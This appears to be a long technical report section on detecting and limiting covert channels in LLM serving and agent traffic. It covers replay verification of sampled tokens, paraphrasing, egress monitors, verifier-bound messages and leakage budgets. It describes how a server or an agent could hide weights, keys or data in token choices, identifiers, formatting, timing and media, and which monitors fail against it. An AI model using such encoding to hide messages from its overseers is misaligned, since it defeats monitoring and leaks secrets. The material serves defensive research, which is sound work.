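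### Counting the accepted tokens

Rinberg and colleagues estimate how likely rounding noise on an honest server is to produce the token that was sent, given the seed. They call this the Fixed-Seed Sampling Likelihood, and the verifier accepts a token if its likelihood is above a threshold. Requiring exact matches would flag honest servers for rounding differences, while ignoring all mismatches would let a server send any token. Each token could then carry about 16 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the size of a typical vocabulary.

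For the inverse probability transform, the verifier models the noise as a bell curve around the random number. Suppose the curve has a standard deviation of 0.01. If the random number in the example is 0.62, almost all of the curve lies in the range for "complete", and the verifier accepts only that token. If the number is 0.799, about 54% of the curve lies in the range for "complete" and 46% in the range for "attached", so the verifier accepts both.

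Let |A_t| be the number of tokens that the verifier accepts at position t. A response with ℓ tokens gets through only if all of them are acceptable, so the server can choose among at most |A₁| × |A₂| × … × |A_ℓ| responses. By the log₂ N rule, the response can carry at most the logarithm of that product:

hidden bits ≤ log₂|A₁| + log₂|A₂| + … + log₂|A_ℓ|

A position with one accepted token contributes log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If the verifier accepts 1, 1, 2, 1 and 3 tokens at five positions, the response can carry at most 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1.58 = 2.58 bits. The accepted tokens depend on the text before them, so the verifier calculates the sum along the response that the server sent. The bound counts every choice that the verifier would accept, so it holds however the attacker encodes the data, even if the accomplice knows the seed.

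### About 0.02 bits per token

Theorem 5.3 in the paper turns this count into a rate. It assumes that each position is "open" with probability p, independently of the others. The verifier accepts q tokens at an open position and only one elsewhere. A long response will almost certainly have no more than a fraction p + δ of its positions open, where δ is a small margin, so the hidden data is limited to

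(p + δ) × log₂ q bits per token

The researchers found that about 2% of positions were open in their experiments, and they suggest approximating the number of choices at each as two. The limit is then 0.02 × log₂ 2, or about 0.02 bits per token. A 500-token response would have about ten open positions and could carry about ten bits.

The theorem requires that the accomplice not know the seed, and that the seed have more bits than the response could hold, which means more than 8,000 bits for 500 tokens. The random number for each token must also depend on the tokens before it. The attacker must also have too little time to search many alternative responses for one with unusually many open positions, which the operator can enforce by requiring the server to answer at a minimum speed.

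Theorem 5.2 is supposed to give a stronger limit under stricter conditions. With h for the entropy of a yes-or-no event, its formula as printed gives

log₂ q − h(1 − p) − (1 − p) × log₂(q − 1) = 1 − 0.14 − 0 ≈ 0.86 bits per token

This is more than 40 times the limit from Theorem 5.3, which is the correct one to use. The formula seems to assume that the accomplice always receives the wrong symbol at a closed position. The result is so high because a symbol that is always wrong carries almost as much information as one that is always right.

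Even the 0.02 figure is approximate. Rinberg and colleagues warn that open positions may not be independent and that an attacker might find prompts that produce more of them.

### Leakage in experiments

Rinberg and colleagues tested the scheme on two Llama and two Qwen models, the largest with 30 billion parameters. They took 500 prompts from a public collection of real chatbot conversations and generated up to 500 tokens for each. Their likelihood estimate was not perfectly calibrated, and it gave the worst possible score to about 0.1% of the honest tokens from the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. They therefore also checked whether each token was among the model's eight most likely. A token with a poor score counts as "suspicious" if it is among those eight, which adds log₂ 8 = 3 bits to the bound, and as "dangerous" if it is not.

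These rules limited the hidden data from Qwen3-30B-A3B to no more than 0.5% of what the server could otherwise send. Leaking the weights of a one-terabyte model from a server with about a terabyte of outgoing traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Prompts of up to 12,000 tokens made the scheme only slightly less effective.

The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10⁻² (1%) for this result, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻²% (0.01%). The graphs support the lower figure, because their axes are in per cent. The rates they show are per token, not per response, so the verifier wrongly labels about one honest token in 10,000 as dangerous. If these errors are independent, about 5% of honest 500-token responses would contain at least one, compared with more than 99% at a rate of 1% per token.

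The scheme may guarantee only about a fivefold slowdown against a careful attacker, rather than 200-fold. The 200-fold figure seems to compare the scheme with a server that can send any token at all, and the resulting gibberish would be easy to notice. A server that keeps its text statistically normal can hide no more than the entropy of that text, which Karvonen and colleagues' measurements suggest is only about 0.4 bits per token for Qwen3-30B-A3B. If the 0.5% refers to the 16 bits of a freely chosen token, the scheme limits the server to 0.08 bits per token, a fifth of that entropy. This estimate is rough because the two papers used different prompts.

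The scheme's protection also depends on how much data the attacker wants to steal. A leak that takes years may be harmless if the model is obsolete by the end. But at 0.02 bits per token, a 256-bit encryption key takes only 12,800 tokens to leak, or about 26 responses of 500 tokens. If the verifier checks only a sample of responses, the server could probably send the whole key in one response without being caught. To protect small secrets, an operator would have to replay every response before releasing it.

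### Checking which model a provider runs

Karvonen and colleagues use the same idea to check whether a company runs the model it advertises. For each token, they calculate how far the replay's top-ranked token beats the one the company sent. In the Gumbel-Max example, this score would be 0.44 if the company had sent "ready" instead of "complete", and zero if the tokens matched. They average the scores over many tokens and compare the result with those from honest runs.

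They generated responses to 2,000 prompts with three models and replayed them on Nvidia H200 GPUs. The table shows how many tokens matched for two of the models.

| How the provider generated the text | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Same GPU type and software as the verifier | Nearly 100% | 99% |
| Four GPUs of the same type working together | 98% | 99% |
| An older GPU type, the A100 | 97% | 99% |
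| Different software, from Hugging Face | 95% | 99% |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits each | 93% | 92% |
| Wrong seed | 85% | 76% |

Most tokens matched even with the wrong seed, because at many positions only one token is likely. A high match rate is therefore weak evidence of honesty unless the verifier knows the normal rate for that exact set-up. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, honest runs on different software produced nearly as many mismatches as runs with compressed weights.

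The averaged scores separate these cases better than the match rates alone. With 300 tokens, a batch from the compressed version of Qwen3-30B-A3B scored worse than an honest batch in more than 99.9% of comparisons. Smaller changes were harder to detect. In one test, the researchers simulated a fault that replaced 1% of tokens with a random choice between the two most likely tokens. When the honest runs came from several types of hardware, the average score did not reveal the fault in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but a score that counted only the most extreme deviations did with 10,000 tokens. An average score could also miss a hidden message that changed only a few tokens.

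A mismatch also has many innocent explanations. Karvonen and colleagues checked five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, differed noticeably from the reference, but both used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explained much of the difference.

These checks used temperature zero, at which the sampler always picks the most likely token and needs no seed. The conference version of *DiFR* notes that anyone can check an open model this way without the provider's help. But a dishonest provider could behave properly at temperature zero and misbehave at other temperatures. To check ordinary requests, the verifier needs the seed and the provider's exact sampling method. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation by having a small model draft tokens for a larger one to check.

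They also propose a more sensitive check, which compares compressed records of the model's internal activity and can detect 4-bit weights from two tokens. It can't detect hidden messages, because a server could choose any text and then calculate matching records for it.

### Random numbers written by a model

Replay should be especially useful for the passwords and random strings that language models write themselves. The seed and the model's probabilities determine such a string just as they determine prose, even if it looks unpredictable. In an informal check described in an online discussion of this research, Llama 3.3 70B was given 99 random numbers and asked for one more. Ten runs at temperature zero produced only two answers, 269 and 982. If a verifier accepted only those two, the number could carry one bit, whereas a free choice among 1,000 numbers could carry about ten.

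This was one prompt and ten runs, so it is only an illustration. Random strings may well have more open positions than prose. If a model spreads its probability evenly over ten digits, the random number could fall close to any of nine boundaries, compared with one if only two tokens are likely. An operator who wants to verify passwords or identifiers should measure honest variation on that kind of output rather than rely on figures from chatbot conversations.

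### Combining evidence from many responses

Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left open how to combine the scores of individual tokens into an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) set the earlier classifier to raise an alarm at the first dangerous token and tested it on streams of 250 responses. It raised an alarm on nearly every honest stream. Even a false-positive rate of 0.01% per token would produce about seven false flags in 70,000 tokens, roughly the length of one stream. The classifier also missed every stream from a leaking server that did not have the seed, because that server's tokens were all among the model's most likely choices.

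Their own test works like a series of bets against the server's honesty. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by a factor after every response:

factor = 1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the response contains a mismatch that rounding is unlikely to explain, and 0 otherwise. q is an upper estimate of how often honest responses contain one, and λ is the size of the bet. If q is 10% and λ is 5, a response with such a mismatch multiplies the stake by 5.5, and one without it halves the stake. For an honest server, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the stake doesn't tend to grow. If half of a server's responses contained such a mismatch, the stake would typically pass 200 after about 11 responses.

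The monitor raises the alarm when the stake has grown 200-fold. By a theorem from 1939, the chance that this ever happens in a fair series of bets is at most 1 in 200. With another 0.5% allowed for errors in estimating q, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, no matter how long the monitor runs. The full method runs seven such bets at once, each with a different definition of an unlikely mismatch, and averages them.

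The new test caught every leaking stream when the server did not have the seed, typically after 6 to 14 responses, and it raised no false alarms. A server that has the seed can make its changes look more like rounding errors, and the results were then much more mixed:

| Model | Honest tokens that differ on replay | Honest responses with a difference | Slowest tested leak caught in every stream (server has the seed) |
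|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41% | 0.036 bits per token |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79% | 0.026 bits per token |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 75% | None, up to 0.030 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87% | None, up to 0.046 |

A leaking server was hardest to detect with the two models whose output varied most when the server was honest. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, so a small rounding difference may change which sub-networks are used. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but say that four models are too few to establish it.

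At 0.030 bits per token, the 250 responses from Qwen3-30B-A3B could carry about 2,100 bits, enough for eight 256-bit keys, without raising an alarm. That is far too slow to steal the model's weights, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that limiting leaks to such rates doesn't protect small secrets. The results strengthen the case for keeping the seed away from the server that runs the model, for example by sampling tokens in an isolated component. The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the operator measures honest variation while the server is known to be trustworthy, and measures it again if the software or the mix of prompts changes.

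### Exact replay

All these methods tolerate some mismatches because they treat rounding as noise. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most of it is deterministic. Repeated runs under the same conditions gave results that were identical to the last bit. The only randomness came from software for certain compressed models, because it lets parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

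A verifier can therefore reproduce a result exactly from a record of five things:

- the GPU model
- the exact weights
- the way the operator divided the work among GPUs
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

The first four rarely change while a server is running. The batch size does, but recording it takes only one number per step. (The sampling seed and settings have to be in the log as well, because Cankaya's list covers only the calculation of probabilities.)

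The verifier doesn't need the same hardware. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates every rounding step of several Nvidia GPUs. In a test on one part of Qwen3-4B with a 4,000-token text, all 71 million intermediate values matched the GPU's.

This imitation is slow, but checking only a sample of responses keeps the computation manageable. Checking 3,200 responses gives a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports one record in 1,000. Cankaya estimates that the basic arithmetic for checking that many responses a day from a large model would occupy about three server processors, and that imitating the rounding would multiply this by at least ten. The program doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which include most leading models, and the experiments used only Nvidia chips.

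With exact replay, the verifier accepts only one token at each position, so the sum of logarithms falls to zero. A leaking server could no longer disguise its changes as rounding errors. It could still affect the rounding by choosing the batch size, unless it ran software whose results don't depend on batch size. According to Cankaya, an earlier version of such software reduced throughput by about 20%, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its V4 models.

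Another approach avoids the rounding problem by using whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes software that does this and produces identical bits on ordinary processors and GPUs. In a test with SAM 2.1, a model that outlines objects in images, the software's selection matched the one from the usual arithmetic at all 65,536 pixels. The paper compares the software's speed only with that of a slower version of the same software, so its speed relative to ordinary software is unclear.

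### When the model itself hides the message

Even an exact replay shows only that the stated model produced the output from the stated input and seed. If the model itself encoded a message in the output, the replay reproduces that message too. Suppose the model in the sales job picked the eight characters of the temporary filename to encode a customer number. The verifier's copy would calculate the same probabilities, use the same seed and write the same eight characters, so the verifier would report a perfect match.

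The limit of 0.02 bits per token covers only departures from what the model would have written, so it doesn't apply to such a message, and the filename can still hold up to 41 bits. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their scheme offers no defence if revealing the weights is the model's intended behaviour.

Replay catches a server that has swapped the approved model for another one. But if the approved weights contain an unwanted trait, such as one learned from another model's number lists, the verifier's copy has it too. If an instruction in the input caused the behaviour, the model will follow the same instruction during replay, although an auditor may find it in the log.

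Replay also can't verify values that the model didn't write. If the agent runs a command to generate the request identifier, the result becomes part of the model's input, and the verifier accepts it without checking it.

A company whose agent runs on a closed model doesn't have the weights, so it can't do even the basic check itself. It has to rely on the model's developer to log the seeds and run the replays.

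## Rewriting messages before they leave

A company that cannot replay its agent's model can still have a second program reword each message before it is sent, so that a recipient who expects a code in the wording receives different wording. This paraphrasing defence doesn't require the model's weights or a guess about the code.

### Wording and meaning

Suppose that an agent hides a message H in a report. An ideal paraphraser would take only the report's meaning M and write a new text T, choosing its words without regard to the original ones. T would then depend on H only through M. A basic theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, limits what T can reveal:

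I(H; T) ≤ I(H; M)

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits one quantity reveals about another. If the agent hides the whole message in its choice of words, the meaning reveals nothing about H and the right-hand side is zero. But a paraphraser that preserves the meaning also preserves any message hidden in it.

An agent summarising sales might have eight equally natural ways to word a sentence and four regions it could reasonably use as an example. The wording can carry 3 hidden bits and the choice of region 2 more. Paraphrasing removes the 3 bits in the wording but leaves the other 2, because changing the region would change the meaning.

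A real paraphraser reads the original words and may keep some of them. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, measured how much hidden information survives paraphrasing. They doubted that models of the time could hide messages well, so they built programs that hid random bits in a model's answers. In most tests, GPT-4 wrote the answers. GPT-3.5 paraphrased each answer, and another program tried to recover the bits. Roger and Greenblatt chose a weaker model as the paraphraser because it would be less able to read a code and pass it on.

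Several of the programs could hide multiple bits per answer without noticeably lowering its quality. Paraphrasing almost always cut this to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Roger and Greenblatt estimated capacity from f, the share of n-bit messages that arrived intact:

C = n − h(f) − (1 − f) log₂(2ⁿ − 1)

where h(f) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability f. This is an average, and a low average can conceal an occasional large leak. If a 30-bit message arrived intact in one answer out of 20, the formula would give only about 1.2 bits per answer.

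Paraphrasing lowered the quality score by 8% on 256 general instructions, but only very slightly on 254 maths questions. Using GPT-3.5 to paraphrase GPT-4's output added about 5% to the price in October 2023 and made users wait about 50% longer.

### Later tests of paraphrasing

Later tests with newer models have been less favourable. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to hide an applicant's nationality in loan summaries, using six codes. As in their other loan experiment, nationality determined the correct decision, and the finances alone predicted that decision about 70% of the time. They compared the mild rewording prompt adapted from Anthropic's method with a more aggressive one, which contained instructions to the paraphraser to disrupt every possible hidden signal while keeping the meaning.

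| Where the code was | Correct decisions before paraphrasing | After mild paraphrasing | After aggressive paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Wording | 100% | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Meaning | 100% | 100% | 95–100% |

The aggressive paraphraser disrupted the codes in formatting and wording, but it also damaged the summaries. Another model compared the paraphrases with the originals and judged that 16% had lost or changed something important, versus 3% for the mild version. In one case, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses. The errors tended to make applicants look better. On summaries with no code, the share of bad loans that a trained model rejected fell from 67% to 59%.

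Anwar and colleagues planted these codes themselves, and note that codes that arise by accident in training may be less robust. The result for meaning should hold more generally because it follows from the information-flow argument. Krzyzanowski, Arcuschin and colleagues, in *Hand and Brain*, also found that signals carried by a model's choices survived paraphrasing. In *Despite Instructions* (2026), rewriting cut recovery of an established signal between agents from 98.8% to 45%, but agents that had to use rewritten messages from the start still learned to communicate.

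A paraphraser can also expose a code instead of destroying it. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to reword reasoning about their coin puzzle so that the Sentinel, the reader without the code, could use it as well as the Receiver could. They penalised any rewording that changed the Receiver's answer. The rewording made the hidden content readable and nearly eliminated the performance gap between the two readers. The method needs access to the Receiver and a task with known answers, so it is better suited to laboratory audits than to screening a company's outgoing messages.

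### Values that have no other wording

Paraphrasing requires a message that can be written in several ways with the same meaning. A nonce, hash or key has only one form, because software compares or calculates with its exact bits. Changing even one character would break the value, so a paraphraser that works correctly will copy it unchanged, along with anything hidden in it.

Roger and Greenblatt gave an early example of this problem. A paraphraser might detect that a large prime in cryptographic code could contain a hidden message, but be unable to generate another suitable prime. They suggested penalising an agent that doesn't take its primes from a common cryptographic library. That removes most of the agent's choice, but it works only for values that many people can share, which excludes keys and nonces because they must be new.

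The solution depends on what else relies on the value. The table assumes a gateway, a program that every outgoing message must pass through.

| Value | What goes wrong if the gateway changes it | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | Replies and logs no longer match the request | Generate it on the platform, or translate it in both directions |
| Seed for a random sample | The auditor's repeat of the draw gives different records | Supply the seed before the draw |
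| Hash of a file | The recipient concludes that the file has changed | Recalculate it from the file that leaves |
| Digital signature | Verification fails | Have a separate service sign the final message |
| Nonce sent with an encrypted message | The recipient cannot decrypt the message | Have a separate service encrypt the message and choose the nonce |
| Key or password | Anyone who has the old value loses access | Have the platform issue it to everyone who needs it |

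The order of these steps matters. The gateway has to finish rewriting before it calculates hashes, and the signing service has to come last.

### Issuing, translating and standardising

The most complete remedy is to have a trusted component issue the value, so that the agent chooses none of the bits. As with signatures, the component should also limit how many values the agent can request, so that the agent cannot choose among them.

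The component can be public. Some organisations publish fresh random numbers on a fixed schedule, and a platform could calculate an identifier from the latest number and the request's position in the log. Anyone could repeat the calculation and confirm that nobody chose the result. This method works for identifiers and seeds, but not for keys or signature nonces, because an outsider could calculate those too.

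Translation is useful when the agent has already produced the identifiers. The gateway draws a new random value for each one, keeps a table of the pairs, and swaps one for the other whenever either appears in a message or a reply, so the bits the agent chose never leave. The gateway needs memory to do this, as Murdoch and Lewis noted of routers that rewrite packet headers, and it must find every place where an identifier occurs.

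Translation preserves the pattern of repeats, because a reply has to refer to the right request. An agent that may refer to any of 1,000 existing records can still convey about 10 bits by choosing one. This is far less than the 122 bits of a version-4 UUID, and a monitor can check whether the chosen record makes sense for the task.

Standardising the representation works for data that can be written in several equivalent ways. Many web services exchange data in JSON, a text format in which each value has a label and the order of the labels usually doesn't matter. Ten labelled values can appear in 3,628,800 orders, enough to hide almost 22 bits. A gateway that always sorts the labels reduces this to zero, and recompressing an archive with a fixed tool does the same for its layout. The gateway needs a similar rule for actions that have more than one name. Standardising doesn't help with the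 values themselves, so a UUID in a sorted request can still carry 122 bits.

### An egress monitor for agents

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a gateway for outgoing traffic (egress) that combines several of these methods. Metere works for Enclawed, whose product includes the monitor, and chose both the tests and the defences, so the results need independent confirmation.

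Metere assumes that an attacker controls the agent, for example through instructions hidden in a document, but not the computer system that runs it. Metere also assumes that the attacker knows how the monitor works. The aim is to make leaks too slow to be useful and to measure any leakage that remains. Metere doesn't try to prove that nothing can leak, because an agent can always convey one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

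Outgoing text passes through up to ten stages in a fixed order. The monitor first puts the text into a standard form and removes invisible characters. It then looks for passwords and random-looking strings, rewords the text, and controls when and how often the agent can send. Each stage can pass, rewrite, delay or cancel a message. If an active stage crashes, the monitor cancels the message.

An operator can reword messages with fixed rules, such as always replacing a word with the same synonym, or with a language model that rephrases the whole text. The language model removes a wider range of signals, but it costs more and an attacker might manipulate it through the text it receives. If the model is unavailable, the monitor sends the text without rephrasing it. An operator who relies on this stage would do better to hold the message instead.

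By default, the monitor changes text only in ways that Metere considers harmless, and blocks likely passwords. The other stages only record what they would have done, so the operator can see how they would affect honest traffic before switching them on.

The monitor also keeps a budget of hidden bits for each destination, which refills at a steady rate. One stage estimates how many bits each message could hide and subtracts that number from the budget. For example, a string in base64, a common way of writing binary data with 64 characters, uses up to six bits of the budget per character. When the budget runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages.

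The monitor does not replace random identifiers, but it can count them against the budget as possible hidden data. Metere acknowledges that this penalises honest traffic. The monitor also inspects only message text. The identifier in the sales job is part of a database request, so it would probably need a separate checkpoint.

### Signed images and sound

Pictures and recordings have much more room for hidden data than text does. The monitor removes sounds that people cannot hear and reduces each colour in an image to 64 levels, which changes it by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. But data can also take the form of audible tones or visible patterns, and Metere argues that no classifier can reliably tell these from real music or pictures.

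Metere therefore exempts media only if they have a valid signature from an approved source, and the monitor alters everything else. When the system starts, an auditor fixes the list of trusted keys and the kinds of media that the system may send, such as charts or synthetic speech. The signature covers a hash of the exact file, so it is not valid for any other file.

A trusted component creates a new signing key each time a media program starts. In the strongest version, the component runs as a separate process and returns only signatures, so the media program controls neither the private key nor the nonce.

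An attacker who takes over the media program can have anything signed until the program restarts, as Metere acknowledges. The agent may also be able to influence what an uncompromised program draws. A signature can confirm that the approved program made a chart, but the agent may have supplied the numbers in it, so an operator still has to check them against their source.

### Estimating what still gets through

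To test the monitor, Metere used 15 programs that hide bits in text, images, sound or timing, each with a matching receiver. If X is the hidden bit and Y is the receiver's answer, the leak per hidden bit is their mutual information:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The sum runs over the four combinations of hidden bit and answer, and each p is the share of trials in which that outcome occurred. If both values of the hidden bit are equally common and the receiver gets each right 75% of the time, the leak is about 0.19 bits.

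Calculating the leak from the receiver's accuracy alone can be misleading. Suppose the monitor has destroyed a signal, so the receiver always answers 0. If 520 of 1,000 hidden bits happen to be 0, the receiver is right 52% of the time, and a formula based on accuracy gives a leak of about 0.001 bits. The mutual information is actually zero, because the receiver gives the same answer whether the hidden bit is 0 or 1.

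Small samples also tend to make mutual information look slightly too high. Metere subtracts a standard correction, (r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2), where r is the number of different hidden values that occurred, c is the number of different answers that occurred, and N is the number of trials. With two hidden values, two answers and 1,000 trials, the correction is 0.0007 bits.

With every text stage active, the measured leak was zero in all the text and timing tests. Under the default settings, four of the nine text signals in Metere's results got through in full, though the monitor recorded all of them. Rounding message send times still let about a fifth of the timing signal through. Sending messages at fixed intervals removed the signal but made users wait.

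For images and sound, the monitor removed every tested signal except one, which it could not remove without ruining the pictures. Metere limited that signal to 3 bits per image. The tests do not include a false-positive rate on honest traffic, so they don't show how often the stricter settings would block ordinary work.

A measured leak of zero also does not prove that the message leaks nothing. By the data-processing inequality, the receiver's answer cannot reveal more about the hidden bit than the message does. The measurement is therefore a lower limit on the leak, and a better receiver might recover more. A budget needs an upper limit, such as the one Paxson and colleagues obtained by compressing DNS queries. If the monitor maps every version of a text to the same output, zero is also the upper limit, but only for those versions.

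### Admitting only verified messages

*Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) proposes a stricter gateway that accepts only messages that pass a fixed set of checks. Each message must follow the current policy and contain only permitted fields in canonical form. Where the rules allow several equally good options, public random numbers decide between them, so the agent cannot generate many versions and send the one that suits it. The sender must also prove cryptographically that it followed the required procedure.

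Each message also includes a hash that depends on its own contents and on the earlier messages. If somebody changes a message after the gateway has accepted it, the hashes no longer match and the gateway rejects the next step. Any paraphrasing or correction by a person must therefore happen before the check, or the changed message must be checked again.

Tailor proves that the total leak is at most what the permitted content reveals plus an allowance for channels that the checks don't fully cover, such as timing and actions outside the conversation. The proof assumes that the operator has set this allowance high enough, so the limit is wrong if the timing channel carries more than the operator thinks.

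The paper also gives a lower limit, based on the log₂ N rule. An agent free to choose among four acceptable plans can convey 2 bits, however strictly the gateway checks the format. Using public random numbers to choose the plan removes this channel, but makes sense only if the plans are equally good. An operator usually wants an agent to choose the best plan, and that choice can carry information.

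Tailor compared simpler defences by training a decoder to guess a hidden state from the messages. The decoder's advantage is how much more often it is right than the best guess made without seeing the messages. The utility score combines task completion, correct formatting and policy compliance.

| Defence | Decoder's advantage | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.315 | 0.705 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.241 | 0.704 |
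| Removing suspicious content | 0.181 | 0.800 |
| Automated overseer | 0.000 | 0.806 |
| Fixed fields only | 0.000 | 0.900 |

Paraphrasing removed less than a quarter of the advantage. Restricting messages to fixed fields removed all of it and gave the highest utility. The high utility probably reflects the tasks, which suited structured messages, and the scoring, which rewards correct format. Even so, the result is good evidence that an operator should use a form instead of free text where a form is enough.

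In strict tests, the full system also reduced the decoder's advantage to zero, with utility of at least 0.886. These figures are not directly comparable with the table because the tests used tightly controlled conditions. In broader tests with open models, the advantage ranged from 0.02 for summaries to 0.35 for planning and negotiation, where agents have more options.

Another test used an attacker that adapted its method. The decoder's advantage was at most 0.05, but the estimated worst leak was 2.585 bits, or log₂ 6, the full capacity of a free choice among six options. These results are hard to reconcile, and the 2.585-bit estimate is the safer basis for a leakage budget.

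A typical turn took 27.5 seconds when every message had a proof. When only one message in six had one, turns without a proof took about a third of a millisecond. Fixed fields alone already reduced the measured advantage to zero, so the results in the table don't show any further benefit from the proofs. The case for them depends on attackers who try to bypass the checks.

### Choosing a daily budget

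The idea of tolerating a slow leak is much older than AI agents. The US Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, which set security standards for government computers, first appeared in August 1983, according to the National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books*, and became a Defense Department standard in December 1985. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* sets three thresholds, which amount to the following over a full day:

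| Rate | Treatment in the Criteria | Bits per day | 256-bit keys per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 bits per second | High | More than 8,640,000 | More than 33,750 |
| Below 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings | Up to 86,400 | Up to 337 |
| Above 1 bit in 10 seconds | The system should be able to audit it | More than 8,640 | More than 33 |

The highest threshold was based on the speed of many computer terminals at the time. The Criteria accepted slower channels because closing them could make a system much less useful. In *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, Proctor and Neumann (1992) objected that many applications should not tolerate even slow channels. Their objection is convincing for small secrets, since a channel at the "acceptable" rate can carry a 256-bit key in under five minutes. A budget should therefore depend on the size of the secret and how long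 it stays valuable.

Suppose an operator replaces a 256-bit key every day. Limiting the covert channel to 128 bits per day would leave a thief with at least 128 unknown bits when the key expires, far too many to guess. This limit is 675 times lower than one bit per second.

In the sales example, the agent sends the auditor 40 messages a day. Each message contains an identifier, a seed, a zip file with 20 files and a covering note. The operator can estimate the note's capacity from Roger and Greenblatt's finding that one model's answers had an average entropy of 783 bits and a length of about 1,270 characters.

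| Part of the message | Possible hidden bits without controls | Control | Bits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 122 | The platform generates it | 0 |
| Seed | 32 | The platform supplies it | 0 |
| Order and times of the files | 369 | The gateway repacks the archive | 0 |
| Covering note | About 783 | The agent picks one of four standard notes | 2 |

Without controls, each message could hide about 1,300 bits, and 40 messages could hide about 52,000. The resulting rate of 0.6 bits per second would be acceptable in most settings under the Criteria, but 52,000 bits is enough to hold about 200 keys.

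With the controls, the agent has five options each time, since it can send one of the four notes or nothing. If the gateway sends messages only at 40 fixed times a day, the total is 40 × log₂ 5, or about 93 bits a day. This is within the limit as long as the monitor also repeats the random draw and confirms that the archive contains exactly the right records.

With a refilling budget like Metere's, an agent that starts with a full budget can use its capacity plus a day's refill in 24 hours. If both are 128 bits, the agent can use 256 bits, which is the whole key. A budget that holds 28 bits and refills by 100 bits a day allows at most 128. With 40 evenly spaced messages, it gains 2.5 bits between messages, slightly more than the 2.32 bits that each can use, so honest messages never have to wait. Like the daily limit on DNS queries, such a budget suits an agent only if the platform generates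 the identifiers.

The operator also needs a combined limit for all destinations. If the agent can write to 50 addresses, each with its own allowance of 128 bits a day, an accomplice who can read them all could receive 6,400 bits a day, enough for 25 keys.
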